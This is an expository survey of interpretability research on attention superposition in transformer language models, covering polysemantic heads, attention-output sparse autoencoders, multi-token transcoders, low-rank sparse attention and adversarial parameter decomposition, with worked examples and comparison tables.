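A head with 64 dimensions can write along up to 64 independent directions. Luger and colleagues point out that it can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. It could use 20 directions for line widths and 20 others for joining split words, and later layers could read either set without help from another head. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether their line-width head works this way.

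There is good evidence that real heads are polysemantic. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. This estimate depends on people's judgement of which roles are related. Some cases are clearer, such as the line-width head and the successor heads that *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* describes. Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", but also complete acronyms and copy tokens.

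### How three behaviours can share two heads

Attention superposition means that a layer has more behaviours than heads and implements some of them as combinations of heads. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". Two heads can avoid this by learning one phrase each, and the same two heads can even implement a third phrase, "keep … on track".

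Suppose both heads attend to "keep", and the rest of their weight goes to a sink that contributes nothing. If all their weight were on "keep", head 1 would add 10 to the logit of "mind" and 7.1 to the logit of "bay", and head 2 would add 7.1 to the logit of "bay" and 10 to the logit of "track".

| Current word | Head 1's weight on "keep" | Head 2's weight on "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "track" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
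| in | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
| at | 0.71 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7.1 | 10 |

At the token "at", softmax gives "bay" about 90% of the probability among these three words, but neither head favours "bay" by itself. Someone studying the heads separately would conclude that one promotes "mind" and the other promotes "track", and would miss the third phrase.

Toy models can learn to do similar things. A model Anthropic described in January 2024 learned five behaviours using two heads. The model in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* also has two heads, and what one of them copies from a token depends on other tokens that this head doesn't attend to. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a modified layer that can separate mixed behaviours. Trained with gates and a penalty for using many of them, the layer learned to give each behaviour its own head.

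These models show that attention superposition is possible, but their tasks were designed to produce it. Some of the tasks may not need it, since a head that copies and a head that suppresses copies might be enough. Luger and colleagues say it isn't clear whether any of the toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads.

### Replacing the layer with sparse features

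Much of the evidence from real models comes from attempts to replace an attention layer with many simple units. If these units are easy to interpret, we can use them in place of heads.

**Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs.** The simplest approach is to train an SAE on what the heads produce. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* uses the weighted sums of value vectors, joined end to end for all heads in the layer. The activation of feature $c$ at position $i$ is then

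$$f_c(i) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_c + \sum_h \sum_j A^{(h)}_{ij}\; w_c^{(h)} \cdot v_j^{(h)}\Big)$$

where $w_c^{(h)}$ is the part of the feature's detecting direction that belongs to head $h$. Each term shows how much one head contributed by reading from one position.

*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports that these SAEs often undo more than 80% of the damage caused by setting the layer's output to zero, with fewer than 20 features active on average. Kissane and colleagues trained them on models with up to 2 billion parameters. The SAEs' features helped explain why GPT-2 small has so many induction heads that seem redundant. Some of these heads respond when a single token repeats, and others when a longer sequence does. A separate analysis without SAEs supported this.

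These SAEs are also easy to train, because they need only one position at a time. However, they take the attention weights as given, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, found these SAEs only moderately useful for tracing how a model reaches an answer. The features they added were often easy to guess from a trace made without the SAEs.

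**Multi-token transcoders.** This method also models how information moves. An encoder like that of an SAE computes an activation $g_c(j)$ at each position $j$ that the layer could read from. Each feature then moves its activations with its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns:

$$f_c(i) = \sum_j \Big(\lambda_c^{(0)}\, \delta_{ij} + \sum_h \lambda_c^{(h)} A^{(h)}_{ij}\Big)\, g_c(j)$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same position and 0 otherwise, which lets a feature stay where it is. The layer's predicted output is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by $f_c(i)$.

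We can now examine a feature at both its source and its destination. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000-feature transcoders on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to inputs that break a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. The $\lambda$s can be negative, and many features add the current token and subtract the previous one, though it is still unclear why.

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues limited each feature to a single head. The transcoders then usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection. They treat these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

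The test doesn't distinguish superposition from redundancy, though. If two heads do the same job, a feature that can use both will also do better than one limited to a single head.

They found signs of sharing between layers too. They trained an SAE on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. They chose the layers with the clearest induction heads, so the result may not hold for other layers.

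Like SAEs on attention outputs, multi-token transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns and so can't explain them. They are also harder to train because they need whole texts.

**Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa).** "Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition" (2025) replaces the layer with thousands of small heads that learn attention patterns of their own. Each one reads along one direction $w_v$ and writes along another, $w_o$:

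$$z_i^{(h)} = \sum_j A^{(h)}_{ij}\; w_v^{(h)} \cdot x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^{(h)}\, w_o^{(h)}$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ at a position write anything there.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
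| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

Lorsa can find the heads in Llama that handle sums. For "36+62=", three of these heads read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

A language model wrote descriptions of Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia-160M, then used those descriptions to predict when each head or feature would be active. Lorsa did better in six of the 24 comparisons, the SAEs did better in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

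Lorsa heads share query and key weights in groups of 64 or 128. Each group is almost an ordinary head with a limit on how many of its output directions can be active, so we may not be able to understand its members independently. In one test, Lorsa failed to explain 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output. This rose only to 12.4% when the query and key weights were fixed to those of the original heads, so the original weights were nearly as good as the learned ones. Most Lorsa heads were also never active.

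Many Lorsa heads draw on several original heads, but it is hard to tell how many. The main text gives about 25% for Pythia-160M, while a breakdown in the appendix gives about half. The breakdown counts a Lorsa head as shared if no original head accounts for more than 90% of its output, which can happen without superposition. For example, one Lorsa head that predicts "you" by induction draws almost equally on two original heads, but both are already known to be induction heads.

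### Behaviours that need many directions

In all three methods, each learned feature writes along a single direction. Luger and colleagues note that this splits up behaviours that write along many directions. For example, an induction head can copy almost any word, but Lorsa has separate induction heads for "you", "ve", last names and abbreviations. Treating them as one behaviour might be simpler.

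We could try to regroup the pieces of a behaviour after they have been split across heads. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that used the same mixture of heads, since these features move different information in the same way. The group sizes varied smoothly, with no natural cutoff between small and large groups. We might expect two typical sizes if some behaviours needed one direction and others needed many.

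The comparison of queries and keys is harder to simplify. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention scores from features that each match one query direction with one key direction. They couldn't reproduce the attention patterns well without many active features. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. Jermyn and colleagues had not worked on this for long, but they suspect that such features are too simple. Lorsa's poor results with fewer comparison dimensions, described earlier, also suggest this.

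Softmax is one reason simple heads can't replace a complex one. In the Aunt Mary Sue example, "Sue" got 84% of the weight among the three names because both matches added to its score. If we give each match its own head, "Sue" ties with "Jones" in one and with "Bob" in the other, so it gets less than half the weight in each, and averaging the two heads' outputs can't restore the 84%.

These results don't show how many directions a typical behaviour needs. Luger and colleagues think that two to six might be enough for most behaviours, but that some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. The behaviour of their answer-selection head may be one of these, though other heads may also contribute to it.

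### Splitting the weights

Transcoders and Lorsa learn a replacement for the layer, and the replacement may produce the right output in a different way. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split up the model's own weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$$

Part $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is what the parts leave out. There can be more parts than dimensions, so their directions can overlap, as features in superposition do.

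A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. To choose one, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to give each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position. Training pushes the importances down, but the model must still make nearly the same predictions when we replace $W$ with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where each $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays as it is. A part with importance 0 can stay, disappear or shrink, and none of this should matter. During training, some of the $r_c$ are random, and others come from an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. A further penalty favours parts that are important on few tokens.

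VPD has to check that the output holds when only some of the unneeded parts are removed, as well as when all of them are. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both might look unimportant, but removing only one changes the logit by 5. VPD therefore has to count both as important. The same requirement prevents VPD from creating a separate part for every training text. Each part could produce the right output for its own text, but the parts for other texts would interfere whenever the adversary left them on.

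Bushnaq and colleagues show the difference with "The princess lost", after which their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping six parts of the model and removing all the others raises this to 0.895. But if an adversary chooses how much of each other part to remove, the probability falls below 0.0005. When they searched for a set that could withstand an adversary, they ended up with 150 parts. They think many published circuits have the same weakness, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else at once.

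### The small model and its parts

The 67-million-parameter model has six heads of 128 dimensions in each of its four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all its weight matrices except the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 available parts, about 10,000 were ever important, and about 205 were important at a typical position. Making half to four times as many parts available hardly changed the number in use. With transcoders, by contrast, a larger dictionary led to more and narrower features.

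The decomposition loses some accuracy. With only the important parts, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had reached this loss after 8 to 12% of its training.

The requirement that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination holds only against a weak adversary. KL divergence, which measures how far the changed predictions are from the original ones, was 0.83 after the adversary had searched for 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore ruins the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training would help, but they don't know how much robustness is necessary.

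In the attention layers, each query or key part reads along one direction for the whole layer but writes something different into each head. Let $u_c^{(h)}$ be what query part $c$ writes into head $h$, and use primes for the key parts. If we leave out $\Delta$, the score in head $h$ is

$$s_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(v'_{c'} \cdot x_j)\;\, (u_c^{(h)})^T R_{j-i}\, u'^{(h)}_{c'}$$

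These are pair terms again, with parts of the weights in place of features. The two dot products are the same in all heads. Only the last factor differs, and it measures how strongly the pair interacts in that head at that distance. The second layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which makes 720 pairs.

### Three behaviours in six heads

Bushnaq and colleagues studied three behaviours in this layer. Here is how its heads, numbered from 0, take part in them:

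| Head | Attending to recent tokens | Attending to syntax boundaries | "It is" and "there is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak to moderate | A few tokens back | Almost none |
| 1 | Strongest | Mainly from a boundary token to itself | Almost none |
| 2 | Weak to moderate | Slight, and only very recent tokens | Almost none |
| 3 | Weak to moderate | Certain boundary tokens, usually nearby | Strongest |
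| 4 | Little or none | Many tokens back | Almost none |
| 5 | Weak to moderate | A few tokens back | Some |

Most heads have more than one behaviour, and every behaviour involves more than one head.

**Recent tokens.** The nearly constant query and key parts described earlier increase attention to recent tokens in more than one head. Most researchers would call head 1 the previous-token head because it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but removing the query part reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

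This query part also belongs to the pair for syntax boundaries, so removing it doesn't test the recent-token pair alone. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also subtracted only that pair's term from the scores. This too removed the attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

The heads probably don't all carry the same information from those tokens. The directions they read from overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or less, though Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak. Spreading the behaviour across heads may let the layer move more information than one head could.

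**Syntax boundaries.** The key part for punctuation and newlines is important on 16% of tokens. Together with the same query part, it makes most heads attend more to earlier full stops, commas and newlines, but at different distances. Information about the last boundary could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, though Bushnaq and colleagues didn't trace how later layers use it.

Another query part responds to verbs that link a subject to a description, such as "is", "seems" and "remain". It usually matters only when the verb follows a word such as "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". In "he was", the query part still responds strongly, but it has little effect on attention because no key part matches it.

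One key part responds to "it", and another responds most strongly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". The detector isn't very precise. A verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The evidence for recent tokens is the most direct because it includes a test in which Bushnaq and colleagues removed a part from the model. For the other two behaviours, they rely on calculated contributions to the scores and on the texts where each part is important.

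### Whether this is superposition

Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method gives perhaps the first satisfying account of attention computations that may involve several heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They published on 4 May 2026, a day before Bushnaq and colleagues put their paper online, so neither group was replying to the other.

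The two statements are compatible because they use different criteria. Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand in any single head and becomes clear only when we look at several together. They exclude the heads that predict line breaks because each makes sense by itself. Attending to recent tokens doesn't qualify either, since we could describe each head that way.

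Bushnaq and colleagues use "superposition" only for layers that spread more computations over a group of heads than the group has heads. They don't apply the term to their own examples, because three behaviours in six heads don't show this. The invented example with "keep" does qualify, because it fits three phrases into two heads and neither head alone favours "bay".

The way VPD defines its parts can also make a behaviour look more spread out across heads than it is. If two heads make unrelated comparisons but read the same query direction $v$, their query matrices might be $u^{(1)} v^T$ and $u^{(2)} v^T$. Stacked, these form a rank-one matrix, so VPD can treat them as one part. This is most likely for a part that is important on almost every token, such as the query part for recent tokens, because the penalty that separates parts works only if they are important on different tokens. The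 parts for "it is" lie mostly in one head, though, so VPD doesn't always spread a behaviour over the layer.

The statement by Luger and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the earlier report from Anthropic, in which Jermyn and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had found "significant evidence of attention superposition". But their evidence was that features which can use several heads perform better on average. They didn't identify a particular behaviour that no single head could explain. So there is good evidence that heads share work, but none of the published cases clearly meets the stricter definition.

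The three behaviours also don't test whether VPD can handle a match that needs many directions, because each involves only one or two pairs of parts. VPD can group parts into larger components based on which ones are important at the same position. The query and key parts of an induction head may never be important at the same position, so this grouping could miss their connection.

### Tests on larger models

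Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared VPD with their own method on one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Matrix | VPD | VPD with a local loss | Their method |
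|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | MLP input, first layer | 37% | 43% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MLP output | 20% | 25% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Attention output | 22% | 24% | 57% |

VPD's results were close to chance in the two largest models, even with a higher cut-off for importance. Cao and colleagues also removed parts from Qwen's weights to change a chosen feature. With their method, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts, while VPD's effect was no more concentrated than that of random parts.

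They think the problem is that VPD learns from changes in the model's final output, which is many layers away from the matrix. The local loss in the table compares the parts with the matrix's own output instead, but it helped only a little. Their method also switches each part on or off together with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, so each part has a meaning from the start.

This comparison gives serious reason to doubt that VPD scales well, but it isn't conclusive. Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed nearly the whole model together. None of the three matrices was a query or key matrix, so the comparison doesn't test the claim about attention scores. Cao and colleagues' method also drops the requirement that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination. Its parts are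 easier to interpret, but we have less reason to think they correspond to separate mechanisms in the model.

Cao and colleagues used their method to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, including the query and key matrices. In an induction head in layer 5, they found a query part for names and a key part for tokens that follow names. Removing both parts suppressed the head's induction pattern.

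This pair can't be the whole explanation. If a text mentions "John Smith" and "Mary Jones" and later says "John", the pair should favour "Smith" and "Jones" about equally, so the head also has to match the particular name. Cao and colleagues didn't find a part as specific as "token after John".
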